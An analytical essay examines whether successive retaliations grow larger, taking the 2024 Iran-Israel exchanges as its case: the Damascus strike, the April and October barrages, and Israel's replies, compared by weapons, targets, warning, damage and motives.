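# Threshold erosion: do successive symbolic retaliations grow larger?

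## What is threshold erosion, and what limit held between Iran and Israel before April 2024?

Threshold erosion is the weakening of a limit on the use of force as the parties to a conflict cross it repeatedly, until it no longer restrains anyone and crossing it causes less shock. The exchange between Iran and Israel in April 2024 is a short example. On 1 April an Israeli air strike destroyed an Iranian consular building in Damascus and killed senior officers of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that runs Iran's military operations abroad. On the night of 13 April Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, its first attack on the country from Iranian soil. Israel replied on 19 April with a strike so small that its targets and damage remained unclear, according to the United States Institute of Peace's chronology, *Timeline*. Israel did not claim the strike, and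 a senior Iranian official told Reuters that Tehran did not plan to retaliate.

After the April 2024 exchange ended quietly, Iran fired on Israel again on 1 October and Israel struck Iran on 26 October, as Brookings' *The road to the Israel-Iran war* (2025) records. Both sides hit harder than they had in April. Perhaps the April attacks had made direct attack ordinary, or perhaps each government felt it had to outdo the last blow to look forceful. These explanations often appear together, but they are different claims and need different evidence.

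The answer also matters for artificial intelligence, because strikes hit data centres in the Gulf in 2026 and some strategists expect rival powers to sabotage each other's AI projects.

### Two claims about repeated attack

A threshold is a limit on the use of force that both sides recognise, written or not. For example, soldiers on both sides of a border know that marching across it means something different from firing near it. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a RAND study, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. It adds that thresholds exist in the minds of the actors rather than in objective reality. A threshold can therefore weaken while every treaty stays in force, if people stop expecting it to hold. The study's example of gas in the First World War is close to a pure case of this.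 After Germany introduced gas, the Allies used it too, and neither side saw the Allies' use as a significant further step.

Symbolic retaliation is meant mainly to show that an attack did not go unanswered, rather than to disable the opponent. A government that loses a general and then fires a few missiles at an empty airfield has retaliated symbolically. Real cases are harder to label because the label depends on intent. Raz Zimmt, an Iran specialist at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Strike, counterstrike* (2024) that Iran's April barrage was "certainly not a symbolic reaction". Western and Israeli officials also said Iran had meant to do severe damage, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, April 15, 2024* (2024). Chatham House's *Iran’s attack on Israel was not the failure many claim* (2024) argued instead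 from Iran's conduct. Iran gave up surprise, told foreign capitals that the strike would be limited, and kept Hezbollah, its strongest ally in Lebanon, out of the operation. The two readings are closer than they sound, because a government can want its missiles to hit an air base and also want the exchange to end there.

An exchange is an attack and the replies to it, up to the point where both sides stop. The April exchange ran from the Damascus strike to the Israeli strike of 19 April. Starting the count with Iran's barrage would make the exchange look like a large attack and a small reply, and would leave out that Iran was answering a single air strike with hundreds of weapons.

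The normalisation claim is that each direct attack makes the next one easier to order and to accept. Maha Yahya, director of the Carnegie Endowment's Middle East centre in Beirut, made a version of it two days after the barrage, writing in *The Israeli-Iranian Shadow War Is Over* (2024) that Iran's direct attack had opened the door to direct Israeli strikes on Iran. The growth claim is that each reply must be larger than the last to look forceful. Iranian officials talked that week as if they believed it. They promised to strike "faster and stronger" if Israel retaliated, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, April 16, 2024* (2024).

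Attacks can become normalised without growing. Two states might, for example, send a handful of drones over the border every month for five years while the public barely notices. Attacks could also grow without being normalised, if the states fought three exchanges in a decade, each heavier than the last, and both cabinets treated every one as a grave departure from normal practice.

*Dangerous Thresholds* uses two cases from the war against Japan to distinguish crossing a limit from increasing force, though neither is a clean example. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945 caused less death and damage than the first firebombing of Tokyo that March, yet American and Japanese leaders both saw it as the start of a new phase. The American campaign against Japanese merchant shipping, fought mainly by submarines, grew from near insignificance until it had wrecked the Japanese economy,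 but no single sinking changed the terms of the war.

Researchers can test the normalisation claim by looking at how much provocation it takes before leaders order a direct attack, how long they hesitate, and how strongly other governments object. To test the growth claim, they need to compare successive strikes, but even if each strike were larger than the last, that would not be enough to establish the claim. A state may hit harder the second time because it has a new military aim or has learned how to get past the other side's defences, and neither reason has much to do with looking forceful.

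### The shadow war

Iran and Israel have been adversaries almost since the Iranian revolution of 1979, when Ayatollah Khomeini's new government broke the Shah's ties with Israel. Journalists and officials have called the conflict that followed a "shadow war". According to the US Congressional Research Service's *Escalation of the Israel-Iran Conflict* (2024), the two countries fought it mostly outside each other's territory, through clashes between Israel and Iran-backed groups, or through covert operations and cyberattacks.

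Iran's main instrument was its network of allied militias: Hezbollah in Lebanon, Hamas in Gaza, the Houthis in Yemen, and armed groups in Iraq and Syria. Iran supplied and supported them, and they did most of the fighting. In *Iran and Israel's Dangerous Gambit* (2024), Nicole Grajewski of the Carnegie Endowment describes the policy behind this, which Iranians called "strategic patience". It let Iran project power through its partners while keeping some deniability and avoiding direct confrontation with Israel.

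Israel's counterpart was the "campaign between wars", a programme of limited strikes and secret operations meant to weaken Iran and its allies without starting a full war. Gadi Eisenkot, who had just retired as chief of the Israeli general staff, and Gabi Siboni, a reserve colonel, set out its aims in The Washington Institute's *The Campaign Between Wars*. Israel would delay war by constantly setting back its enemies' build-up of weapons, expose their secret military activity, and put its own forces in the best position if war came anyway. Eisenkot and Siboni conceded that such operations could themselves set off a war, but said Israel managed the risk strictly.

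The campaign began in Syria in the early 2010s. Amy McAuliffe, a former assistant director of the CIA, explains in The Times of Israel's *How Israel’s ‘campaign between the wars’ risks further straining ties with US* (2026) that the danger of escalation was lower there because Hezbollah had less advanced weaponry than in Lebanon. By 2019 the campaign had reportedly spread to Iraq and Lebanon. Israel chose actions that it judged Iran would consider too minor for significant retaliation. The Modern War Institute's *Israel’s Campaign Between the Wars* counts hundreds of reported air strikes from 2013 onwards, mostly on arms shipments, depots and command posts in Syria. Israeli attacks on Iranian interests had become routine, at least in Syria, long before 2024. It is less clear that they stayed small, since McAuliffe describes a campaign that grew bolder and wider over the years.

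USIP lists dozens of separate operations inside Iran between 2010 and 2024. Others attributed nearly all of them to Israel, which did not claim them. Assassins killed five nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2020. The Stuxnet computer virus, allegedly built jointly by the United States and Israel, destroyed centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant, at least 1,000 of 9,000 by one estimate. Explosions damaged Natanz again in July 2020 and April 2021. From 2021, small four-rotor drones hit a centrifuge workshop, a drone base, the Parchin military complex and a weapons plant in Isfahan.

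### The limit, and what had already strained it

Before April 2024, neither state openly attacked the other's territory from its own. The limit depended far more on how a state attacked than on how much damage it did. In February 2022, six Israeli drones reportedly destroyed hundreds of Iranian drones at a base near Kermanshah in western Iran, probably more damage than Israel did on 19 April 2024. But the drones were small, a Lebanese broadcaster said they had taken off from Iraqi Kurdistan, and Israel did not take responsibility, so Iran could choose how much attention to draw to the attack.

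The limit was unwritten, so the evidence that both sides recognised it comes from their behaviour and expectations. Zimmt told The Christian Science Monitor that Israelis had got used to Iranian attacks through allied militias, through Syria or through terrorism. He said Israel had assumed for years that Iran would retaliate directly only for an attack on its nuclear facilities. Silence also seems to have been part of the arrangement. An analysis in The Conversation (2024) explains Israel's refusal to acknowledge its killings as a way of sowing doubt about who was responsible. When the former prime minister Naftali Bennett admitted in December 2023 that he had ordered the raid on the drone base, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu accused him of "grave irresponsibility", as The Jerusalem Post (2023) reported. The rebuke is weaker evidence for a rule of silence than it seems, because Netanyahu's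 stated objection was that only a sitting prime minister may make such claims.

Bennett's admission also shows that the limit had already weakened. Israel had aimed its attacks inside Iran almost entirely at the nuclear programme, and had struck the Revolutionary Guards in third countries such as Syria. In 2022 it began to attack the Guards inside Iran, a change that The Economist's *Israel’s prime minister explains his new approach to Iran* described at the time. By Bennett's account, which Al-Monitor's *Naftali Bennett* (2023) summarises, the raid on the base answered two failed Iranian drone attacks on Israel that same month. All Israel News adds that both drones came down over Iraq. If they took off from Iran, Iran had tried to hit Israel from its own soil two years before the April 2024 attack, which is usually described as the first.

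Iran answered the loss of the base by bombing a compound in Erbil, in Iraqi Kurdistan, which it called a headquarters of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. After an Israeli strike in Damascus killed Razi Mousavi, a senior Guards adviser, in December 2023, Iran fired ballistic missiles at Erbil, and a Guards commander publicly described the target as a Mossad base. By then Iran had openly used its own missiles against what it said were Israelis, but none had landed in Israel.

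In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling uses the term "tactics of erosion" for small violations that are each too slight to provoke the threatened response. His example is a child who has been told to stay out of the water. The child dangles his feet from the bank, then stands in the shallows, then wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Much of what happened between 2021 and early 2024 fits this pattern, but the attacks of April 2024 do not, because Iran announced its barrage while the drones were still in the air.

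The Israeli strike in Damascus that preceded the barrage looks more like a misjudgement than a probe. Israel had killed Iranian officers abroad scores of times with little visible reaction, and this strike must have seemed like another such killing. But the building was a consulate, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, declared that an attack on it was an attack on Iranian soil. *Dangerous Thresholds* calls this inadvertent escalation, in which one side deliberately does something it does not consider escalatory but the other side does. After the barrage Hossein Salami, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, announced "a new equation", a term Iranian and Israeli officials use for a rule of the form "if you do this, we will do that". He was trying to replace the old threshold with a rule that Iran would from then on answer attacks on its people, property or interests anywhere with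 an attack from Iran itself.

### What makes one strike larger than another

Testing whether retaliations grow larger requires a definition of "larger", which could mean at least five things. The simplest measure is the number of weapons fired. Israel's military counted at least 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles in Iran's April 2024 barrage. Such counts are a better measure of Iran's attacks than of Israel's, because Israel tends to fire few weapons and say little about them.

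The type of weapon can matter more than the number. A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns its fuel early and then falls on its target along a high arc, covering the distance from Iran to Israel in minutes. A cruise missile flies low under engine power the whole way. A drone is a pilotless aircraft, and the attack drones that Iran sends over long distances take hours to arrive. Interception means destroying any of these in flight, usually with another missile or from a fighter aircraft. A hundred ballistic missiles are therefore a much graver attack than a hundred drones. Chatham House argued that if Iran had wanted to inflict serious pain in April 2024, it would have sent a greater share of fast, accurate ballistic missiles.

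Warning also affects the size of an attack. Iran's foreign minister said his government had told neighbouring countries 72 hours ahead, and Grajewski judges that this gave the defenders ample time to intercept most of the incoming weapons. The choice of targets is another measure of size. Iran's chief of staff said the main targets were an air base and an intelligence post, both of which he linked to the Damascus strike, although some commentators in Iran had called for an attack on the Israeli nuclear site at Dimona.

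A strike's visible effect is the impacts, damage, deaths and disruption that audiences see. The barrage had little. Israel reported that it and its partners had stopped 99 percent of the weapons, a figure that USIP's *Iran's Unprecedented Attack on Israel* (2024) repeats, and early reports were of one person injured. The Damascus strike had killed seven Guards officers with a few missiles, so Iran's reply used many times more weapons than the attack it answered but caused fewer deaths.

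The attacker alone decides the first four of these, but visible effect also depends on the defender. A government can fire far more than it did last time with a smaller visible effect. This complicates the growth claim, which is about looking forceful, because leaders most directly control how much they fire, which is not what their audiences see.

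## How large was each of the four strikes of 2024?

Most of the numbers for the four strikes that Iran and Israel exchanged in 2024 come from their governments or from the United States, Israel's main ally. All three had reasons to overstate or understate the figures. Outside evidence, mainly videos and satellite images, corrects only some of them.

### The Damascus strike and Iran's April barrage

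Israel killed seven Guards officers in Damascus on 1 April. Three were generals, according to The Iran Primer, USIP's website on Iran. The Wilson Center's *Israel’s Strikes on Iran Deepen Middle East Tensions* reports two generals killed, and more than a dozen dead in all.

Iran fired roughly 320 drones and missiles in its reply, Operation True Promise, based on the Israeli military's counts the next morning (IDF, 2024). *Iran's Second Missile Attack on Israel* (Krzyzaniak, 2024), written for the monitoring project Iran Watch, gives the same numbers except for cruise missiles, where it lists about 36 and the IDF "more than 30". Israeli commanders also gave a total of 350, which included weapons fired by Iran's allies from Lebanon, Iraq and Yemen.

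Iran said it had given its neighbours 72 hours' notice, and the order of launch gave the defenders more time. Iran sent the drones first, and they can take up to nine hours to reach Israel. Cruise missiles need about two hours, and Iran fired the ballistic missiles last. Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2024) relays an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War that the mix resembled Russian attacks on Ukraine, which combine drones and missiles to overwhelm air defences. The drones may have served both to warn the defenders and to keep them busy.

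Israel claimed to have intercepted 99 percent of the weapons, but accounts differ on how many ballistic missiles got through. According to The Iran Primer's *U.S.: Iran's Unprecedented Attack on Israel*, the IDF said that none of the drones or cruise missiles entered Israel, and American forces alone shot down 80 drones and at least six ballistic missiles. CBS News' *Israel says Iran's missile and drone attack largely thwarted* cites American officials who said that five ballistic missiles got through, four of them at the Nevatim air base in southern Israel, which houses F-35 fighters. The fifth seemed to be heading for a radar site in the north and missed. Another American official told ABC News that at least nine missiles hit two bases, five of them at Nevatim, according to Israel National News' *Missile fire from Iran*.

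Five hits out of 320 weapons would mean that 98.4 percent failed to get through, and nine hits would mean 97.2 percent, so Israel's figure of 99 percent is only slightly too high. As an interception rate, though, it is much too high. One official told CBS that roughly half of the 120 ballistic missiles had failed on launch or crashed in flight. If about 60 missiles failed by themselves, the defenders could have shot down at most about 80 percent of what Iran launched. Of the 60 or so ballistic missiles that flew properly, between 8 and 15 percent hit Israel. Binnie (2024), in *IRGC improves performance for second long-range attack on Israel*, an analysis for the defence publisher Janes, also judges the 99 percent an exaggeration.

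The damage was slight on either count. CBS reported that the missiles hit a runway, an empty hangar and a disused hangar at Nevatim, and ABC's source said a C-130 transport plane was also damaged. The Times of Israel's *IAF fighter jets down Iranian drones; footage shows minor damage to airbase* also reported a crater in a road near Mount Hermon. Falling shrapnel severely injured a Bedouin girl, the only serious casualty that Israel reported. *Iran and Israel Escalating to a New Level* (2024), from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, says the barrage killed one person. It seems to be the only source that reports a death, and Israel had little reason to hide one, since it would have strengthened its case against Iran.

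Both governments claimed success. Israel's military spokesman said Iran had hoped to put Nevatim out of action and had failed. Iran presented the barrage as an answer to Damascus. Hossein Salami, who commanded the Guards, had just announced a new equation, but Binnie recalls that he also gave an interview about how hard it was to penetrate Israel's missile defences.

### Israel's reply of 19 April

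Early reports confirmed little more than that Israel had retaliated. ABC News' *Israel retaliates as missiles strike a site in Iran, US officials say* (2024) cited a senior American official who confirmed the strike, and Iranian state media reported an explosion near Isfahan and a suspension of flights to three cities.

According to a later, fuller account in The Iran Primer's *Iran’s Missile Assault on Israel*, Israeli aircraft reportedly stayed outside Iranian airspace and fired three missiles at an air-defence radar protecting the Natanz nuclear facility. Iran's defences did not detect the missiles. PISM says the strike destroyed the radar, which belonged to a battery of Russian-made S-300s, Iran's most advanced air-defence system. The Iran Primer says only that the missiles damaged their target.

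No source reports any deaths. Israel did not comment on the strike, and an Iranian official told Reuters that there had been no missile attack, only drones that Iran had shot down. If the later account is right, Israel answered about 320 weapons with three missiles. The strike had some military effect, because an S-300 battery depends on its radar. But losing one radar did not disable Iran's defences, and the strike's main value to Israel was probably to show that its missiles could reach a site near Natanz undetected.

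### Operation True Promise 2

Iran's second attack, on 1 October, followed the killings of the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh, the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah and a Guards general. This time Iran fired only ballistic missiles. Krzyzaniak puts the number at about 180, as does *Iran Update, October 1, 2024* (Braverman, Ganzeveld and colleagues, 2024). According to Binnie, Israel's spokesman said more than 180, the Pentagon about 200 and the Guards 200. None of the sources explains the gap, but some counts may include missiles that failed soon after launch.

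The missiles were also better on average. Krzyzaniak concludes from launch footage and debris that Iran relied more on its newer solid-fuel missiles, which need less preparation before launch than liquid-fuelled ones. Iranian state media said the Guards had used the Fattah-1, which Iran advertises as hypersonic, for the first time. The Fattah-1 and the Kheibar Shekan, another solid-fuel missile, can reach Israel within 12 minutes.

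Iran gave little or no notice, and the operation lasted less than 45 minutes. But Braverman and colleagues report that Israel had evacuated its intelligence base at Glilot, north of Tel Aviv, before the missiles arrived, and they presume that most of Israel's F-35s were already in the air.

Iran targeted three air bases (Nevatim and Hatzerim in the south, Tel Nof in the centre) and the Mossad headquarters on the northern side of Tel Aviv. In April it had aimed at northern and southern Israel. Braverman and colleagues consider this shift very important. Israel normally intercepts only the missiles heading for populated areas, so it can let many of those aimed at desert bases fall. In crowded central Israel it has to try to stop nearly all of them. Iran aimed a large number at a small, densely populated area, which forced the defenders to use many interceptors at once. The update concludes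 that Iran probably meant to overwhelm them and do significant damage.

More missiles got through than in April. Israel and the United States now claimed to have intercepted only "the majority", and PISM reports at least two dozen explosions on the ground. Videos that NPR and the investigations group Bellingcat located show warheads landing around Nevatim and Tel Nof, according to OPB's *How Iran's missile strike on Israel appears to have hit some targets* (2024). One video from Tel Nof seems to show secondary explosions, which would mean a missile had set off ammunition or fuel. Israel acknowledged hits on its bases but denied any damage to aircraft, munitions or critical infrastructure. The number of impacts is an imperfect measure of Iran's success. Krzyzaniak points out that some missiles may have evaded the defences, while others may have landed because Israel chose not to intercept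 them.

Many of the missiles missed. Binnie places one crater about 500 metres from the presumed Mossad headquarters, which showed no sign of damage. Another hit a school in Gedera, about 5 kilometres from Tel Nof, but two other bases are also close enough that the intended target is unclear. Falling missile debris killed a Palestinian man near Jericho in the West Bank, and shrapnel lightly injured two Israelis.

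The Guards claimed, without offering evidence, that 90 percent of the missiles had hit their targets. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, called Israel's defences "more fragile than glass". The American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the attack "defeated and ineffective". Sullivan described the damage more accurately, but the Guards had more success to point to than in April.

### Israel's strike of 26 October

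Israel waited 25 days to carry out the retaliation its government had publicly promised. American pressure helped keep nuclear and energy sites off the target list. According to press reports, Israel told Iran a few hours beforehand what it would hit, although neither government published such a message.

Grajewski (2024), in *Iran Has Shown Its Vulnerabilities*, calls Israel's October strike the largest single attack on Iranian territory since the war with Iraq in the 1980s. Israel claimed to have used more than 100 aircraft against 20 targets. The aircraft flew more than 2,000 kilometres and allegedly fired air-launched ballistic missiles, which are harder to intercept than ground-launched ones. They attacked in three waves, the first against air defences in Syria and Iraq and then in Iran, and the other two against military sites and missile factories.

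Grajewski cites reports that Israel targeted four S-300 batteries around Tehran and near important nuclear and energy sites. Early satellite images showed destroyed buildings at Parchin, Khojir and Shahroud, where Iran made solid fuel for missiles. Israel aimed in particular at the industrial mixers that blend this fuel. Sanctions make the mixers very hard for Iran to replace, and some Israeli and American sources estimated that production would take a year to recover. The strike also hit a drone factory and a building at Parchin that Iran had once used for nuclear weapons research, and killed four soldiers of Iran's regular army.

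Iran's air defence command admitted attacks on military centres in Tehran, Khuzestan and Ilam provinces, but said it had intercepted incoming missiles and limited the damage. State media called the claim of 100 aircraft and 20 targets exaggerated. Two days after the strike, Grajewski warned that it was too early for a full assessment. Still, the satellite images support Israel's account of the fuel plants, while no comparable evidence supports Iran's claim that 90 percent of its missiles hit their targets on 1 October. The figure of 100 aircraft is weaker evidence because it comes from Israel alone and, given the length of the flight, probably includes tankers and escorts that dropped nothing.

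Netanyahu said the "precise and powerful" attack had achieved its goals. Khamenei told Iranians neither to exaggerate it nor to play it down. Both governments said openly that Israel had bombed Iran and disagreed only about how well the attack had gone. Six months earlier, Israel had kept silent and Iran had denied that any missiles had arrived.

### The four strikes compared

The table compares the strikes on the measures of size from the previous section, with visible effect split into impacts, damage and deaths. "Disputed" means that governments or sources disagree on the figure.

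| Measure | Iran, 13–14 April | Israel, 19 April | Iran, 1 October | Israel, 26 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons fired | About 320, or 350 with allies' launches | Reportedly 3 | About 180 to 200 (disputed) | No published count; over 100 aircraft claimed (disputed) |
| Type | About 170 drones, 30 to 36 cruise missiles, 120 ballistic missiles | Missiles from aircraft | Ballistic missiles only, more of them new | Reportedly ballistic missiles from aircraft |
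| Warning | 72 hours by Iran's account, then hours of drone flight | None known | Little or none from Iran | Public threats; reportedly a message hours before |
| Targets | Mainly Nevatim air base; also sites in the north | One air-defence radar near Isfahan | Three air bases and the Mossad headquarters | 20 sites claimed (disputed), including air defences and missile factories |
| Impacts | 5, or at least 9 (disputed) | The radar | At least two dozen; Iran claimed 90 percent hits (disputed) | No reliable count |
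| Damage | Minor | One radar damaged or destroyed | Minor by Israel's account (disputed) | Heavy at fuel plants and air defences; "limited" by Iran's account (disputed) |
| Deaths | None; PISM reports 1 (disputed) | None reported | 1 | At least 4 |
| Attacker's public account | An answer to Damascus | Silence | A resounding success | All goals achieved |

Whether Iran's October attack was larger than its April attack depends on what one counts. The total number of weapons fell by 44 percent, from about 320 to about 180. The number of ballistic missiles rose from about 120 to about 180, a factor of 1.5, or nearly 1.7 if the Pentagon's figure of 200 is right. According to The Iran Primer, the Pentagon's early assessment was that the October attack was about twice the size of the April one "in terms of scope". Neither count doubled, so the Pentagon must have meant something broader than the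 number of weapons.

The total weight of explosives is a rough way to count drones and missiles together. Israel's military estimated that the April weapons, including those of Iran's allies, carried about 60 tons of warheads and explosives, and that each ballistic missile carried over 880 pounds (about 400 kilograms). At that weight, the 120 ballistic missiles would account for about 48 tons, or four fifths of the total. If the October missiles carried the same load on average, 180 of them would come to 72 tons, a fifth more than the April total. But the October missiles were of different types, and lighter warheads could erase that difference. Still, the drones contributed little of the April weight by this estimate, so a 44 percent fall in the number of weapons need not mean a smaller attack.

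The visible effect of Iran's attacks grew more than their firepower between April and October. There were at least two dozen impacts in October, against five or nine in April, roughly a three- to fivefold increase. About 13 percent of the October missiles reached the ground in Israel, against 4 to 8 percent of the ballistic missiles in April. Audiences also saw the October impacts in and around Tel Aviv, where many more people live than near the desert bases. The October attack was faster, harder to stop and more frightening, but deaths and lasting damage hardly changed.

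Israel's two strikes are easier to compare because the second was larger by almost every measure. The number of sites went from one to a claimed 20, deaths from none to at least four, and damage from one radar to several air-defence batteries and part of Iran's missile industry. Iran says Israel exaggerated, but even if the true number of sites was half of Israel's claim, the second strike hit ten times as many as the first. The exception is warning. Israel seems to have told Iran more in advance in October than in April, perhaps because a strike of that size was more likely to look like the start of a war.

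The Wilson Center writes that the strikes "grew larger or more sophisticated with each round". This holds if a round means one Iranian attack together with Israel's reply, so that April is one round and October another. It does not hold for each strike in turn, unless Israel's reply of 19 April counts as more sophisticated than the barrage it answered. By any other measure, that reply was far smaller. Deaths did not rise steadily either. The Damascus strike, which started the sequence and took place outside both countries, killed more than a dozen people, while the four strikes that followed killed none, none, one and at least four.

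### Whether October was still symbolic

Israel's strike of 19 April fits the definition of symbolic retaliation well, and PISM calls it "mainly symbolic". Israel's strike of 26 October does not fit, because it targeted fuel mixers that Iran could not easily replace. A government that wanted only to be seen responding would not need to do that. Grajewski does call one part of the operation "symbolic", the attack on the old nuclear research building at Parchin.

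Israel could still call the operation limited because it spared nuclear sites and the oil industry, but the strike was meant to disable. Grajewski thinks even "limited" is misleading, because the loss of air defences left Iran more exposed to attacks on the sites Israel had spared. The measures in the table record what each strike destroyed, but not how much easier it made the next one.

Iran's attack of 1 October is harder to classify. Braverman and colleagues argue that Iran would not have used so many ballistic missiles on an attack "for show". That argument is weaker than it looks, because Iran had fired about 120 of them in April, in an attack that Chatham House and others read as restrained. The Institute for the Study of War had also seen an attempt to overwhelm the defences in April, so that intention alone cannot distinguish the two attacks. The better evidence that the October attack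 was not for show is that Iran dropped the long notice and the slow drones, which had given the defenders time to prepare in April, and aimed at a part of the country where Israel could not let missiles fall.

Iran's October strike also showed signs of restraint. Iran chose military and intelligence targets, stopped after two waves, and threatened further attacks only if Israel retaliated. Krzyzaniak judges that its missiles were too inaccurate, or their warheads too small, to disable specific valuable targets even when they got through Israel's defenses. Iran's commanders had seen the results of the April strike and may have known this, in which case they would have expected a spectacle with some damage rather than a crippled air force. It is equally possible that they thought the newer missiles would do better.

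On balance, Iran's October barrage looks like an attempt to do real harm that was also meant to be seen, so "symbolic" describes it poorly. Of the four strikes, only Israel's on 19 April is a clear case of symbolic retaliation, while the status of Iran's April barrage is in dispute. The events of 2024 are therefore a weak test of whether symbolic retaliations grow while remaining symbolic. Israel's second strike was larger than its first, but it was a different kind of operation, with a military purpose that could account for much of its size.

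## Why were the October 2024 strikes heavier than those of April?

Officials and analysts gave several reasons for the heavier strikes of October. Iran's April barrage had failed to deter Israel, Israel had since killed more prominent people, and Israel's defences had made Iran's weapons look ineffective. Some also thought that the two governments now wanted to do damage rather than send a signal, or that the United States was restraining Israel less. These reasons could all be true, but only some involve a need to look forceful, so the claim that successive symbolic retaliations grow larger depends on which reasons the evidence supports.

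### The equation that did not hold

On 14 April Salami announced a "new equation" under which Iran would respond from its own soil to Israeli attacks. Mohammad Bagheri, the armed forces' chief of staff, warned the same day that if Israel acted again, in Iran, Syria or elsewhere, "our next operation will be much larger", according to USIP's *Tehran*. President Ebrahim Raisi promised a severe and painful response to even the smallest action.

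If Iran fired more in October to enforce this rule, Israel should have kept attacking after April, and Iran should have answered at least the serious attacks as they happened. Israel did keep attacking, and Grajewski lists strikes on Iranian interests in Syria and then an assassination in Tehran. But Iran left nearly all of these attacks unanswered. Israel first broke the rule within five days of Iran's April strikes, when it hit the radar near Isfahan. The Institute for the Study of War reported that an Iranian deputy foreign minister had just promised to answer such an attack within a "few seconds", yet Iran did not fire on Israel again for more than five months.

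The failure to deter therefore does more to explain why Iran's leaders thought they needed a second strike than why they launched it when they did. It also gave them a reason to make the strike heavier. The April barrage had done Israel very little damage, so a threat to repeat it would not have frightened anyone. Iran had also promised something much larger, and doing less would have made its threats harder to believe.

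This resembles the growth claim, but with a different baseline. Israel's last direct strike had used about three missiles, and Iran could have exceeded that with a tenth of what it fired on 1 October, so if Iran's leaders felt they had to outdo an earlier strike, it was their own April barrage.

### The killings of July and September

In late July Israel killed Ismail Haniyeh, the political leader of Hamas, in Tehran. He had met Khamenei and the new president, Masoud Pezeshkian, hours before, according to Al Majalla's *Iran-Israel strikes normalise the militarisation of the Middle East*. On 27 September an Israeli air strike in Beirut killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, and Abbas Nilforoushan, a Guards general. The Guards named all three of the dead when they announced the October barrage.

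If these killings explain the heavier strike, Iranian officials should have treated them as worse than the Damascus strike, and Iran should have responded soon after them. Bagheri said that Iran had held back after Haniyeh's death because the Americans and Europeans asked for time to arrange a ceasefire in Gaza. After the deaths of Nasrallah and Nilforoushan, he said, the situation was "no longer tolerable". The Iran Primer quotes Pezeshkian and the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, giving much the same account. That account suited them, because it presented two months of inaction after a killing in their own capital as a concession to diplomacy. But the timing partly supports it, since Iran fired four days after the Beirut strike, compared with 12 days after the Damascus one.

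Israel killed fewer Guards generals before the October strikes than before those of April, one in Beirut compared with two or three in Damascus. But the later killings were a far more serious provocation politically. Haniyeh was a guest of the Iranian state, and Al Majalla says that Iran had always treated an attack on Nasrallah as a red line.

The Soufan Center's *Iran Launches Missile Assault Against Israel, Leaving the Middle East on Edge* (2024) adds that Iran's allies had begun to doubt its commitment, because it had neither avenged Haniyeh nor responded to Israel's campaign in Lebanon. It describes Iran as caught in a "Catch-22", in which doing nothing would signal weakness and attacking could bring a full Israeli assault on Iranian territory. The audience for the October barrage thus included Hezbollah and Hamas as well as Israel and the Iranian public. Allies in trouble mainly want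 to know whether Iran will act, and a strike no larger than April's could have shown that. But a second barrage that the defenders stopped almost completely would have done little to reassure them.

### What Iran changed after April

In October, Iran's commanders kept almost exactly the parts of the April attack that had worked and changed those that had failed, as would be expected if they were reacting to April's interceptions. By Israel's account, only ballistic missiles had got through in April, and Iran fired nothing else in October.

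*The Israel-Iran War Enters a New Stage*, Kasapoğlu's analysis for the Hudson Institute, explains that Iran gained surprise in October by not using slow drones. It also gave up an advantage, because such drones are hard for radar to track and had complicated Israel's defence in April. Iran did not even issue the usual warning to pilots, and several airliners flew dangerously close to the launch sites. According to Braverman and colleagues, the Guards also claimed to have aimed Fattah missiles at Israel's Arrow system, which had stopped most of the ballistic missiles in April. Kasapoğlu knew of no open-source evidence that Iran had used the Fattah-1.

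Sources disagree about how much warning Iran gave in April. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Iran's Attacks* (2024), an American official denied that there had been 72 hours' notice and said Iran had needed the days before the attack to prepare. If he was right, reduced diplomatic warning explains less of the difference between the two attacks, and the main change in October was that Iran left out the drones. But the defenders had plenty of time in April, whether or not Iran meant to give it to them. The same official described ten days of preparation by the United States and its partners, and a reporter on the call pointed out that Iran had announced its intentions in public for more than a week.

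It is harder to say why the misses mattered to Iran. Khamenei had said on 21 April that Iran's show of will mattered more than how many missiles it fired or how many hit. If the commanders had agreed, they could have repeated the April attack. They redesigned it instead, so at least some of them must have minded the misses. Either a government embarrassed by its failures or one that simply wanted to damage air bases would have made these changes. Iran does not seem to have cared much about the total it could announce, because it chose to leave out cheap drones, which would have raised that total.

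### Display or damage

Iran may have meant the April barrage as a display and the October one to do damage, but both parts of this explanation are doubtful. Salami and Raisi described the April attack as deliberately limited, but only after it had achieved little, when this was the most flattering explanation they could give. The American official on the April call said that Iran had clearly intended "to destroy and to cause casualties", and that the attack was at the high end of what Washington had expected. He also had a motive for saying so, because defeating a more dangerous attack would be more impressive. He added that Iran had sent a message through Switzerland during the attack, suggesting that Iran would be done once the attack ended.

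In October Iran again stopped after a single night. Kasapoğlu found no sign that the missiles had disabled or even severely damaged any air base, and Israel was bombing Hezbollah the next day. It is hard to infer Iran's intent from these results, because a failed attempt to cripple a base can look much like a successful attempt to frighten people. The simplest reading is that Iran had roughly the same aim both times, to do some real damage and then end the exchange, and that it chose better means in October. The case that Israel changed its aim is much stronger.

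### What the United States asked of Israel

American restraint on Israel did not simply loosen between April and October. Washington asked less of Israel in October, but Israel still did not hit whatever it wanted.

On the night of Iran's April barrage, President Biden told Netanyahu that Israel had come out of the exchange far ahead. American officials would not say publicly that Israel should do nothing, but The National's *No plan B* says Israel defied American advice to "take the win". On 1 October a reporter asked Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, whether Biden was recommending a similarly limited response this time. Sullivan declined to answer, but promised "severe consequences" for Iran and said the United States would work with Israel to impose them, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*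 (2024). The next day Biden said he and the other G7 leaders agreed that Israel had a right to respond but should do so "proportionally". The Iran Primer records that he also opposed a strike on Iran's nuclear sites.

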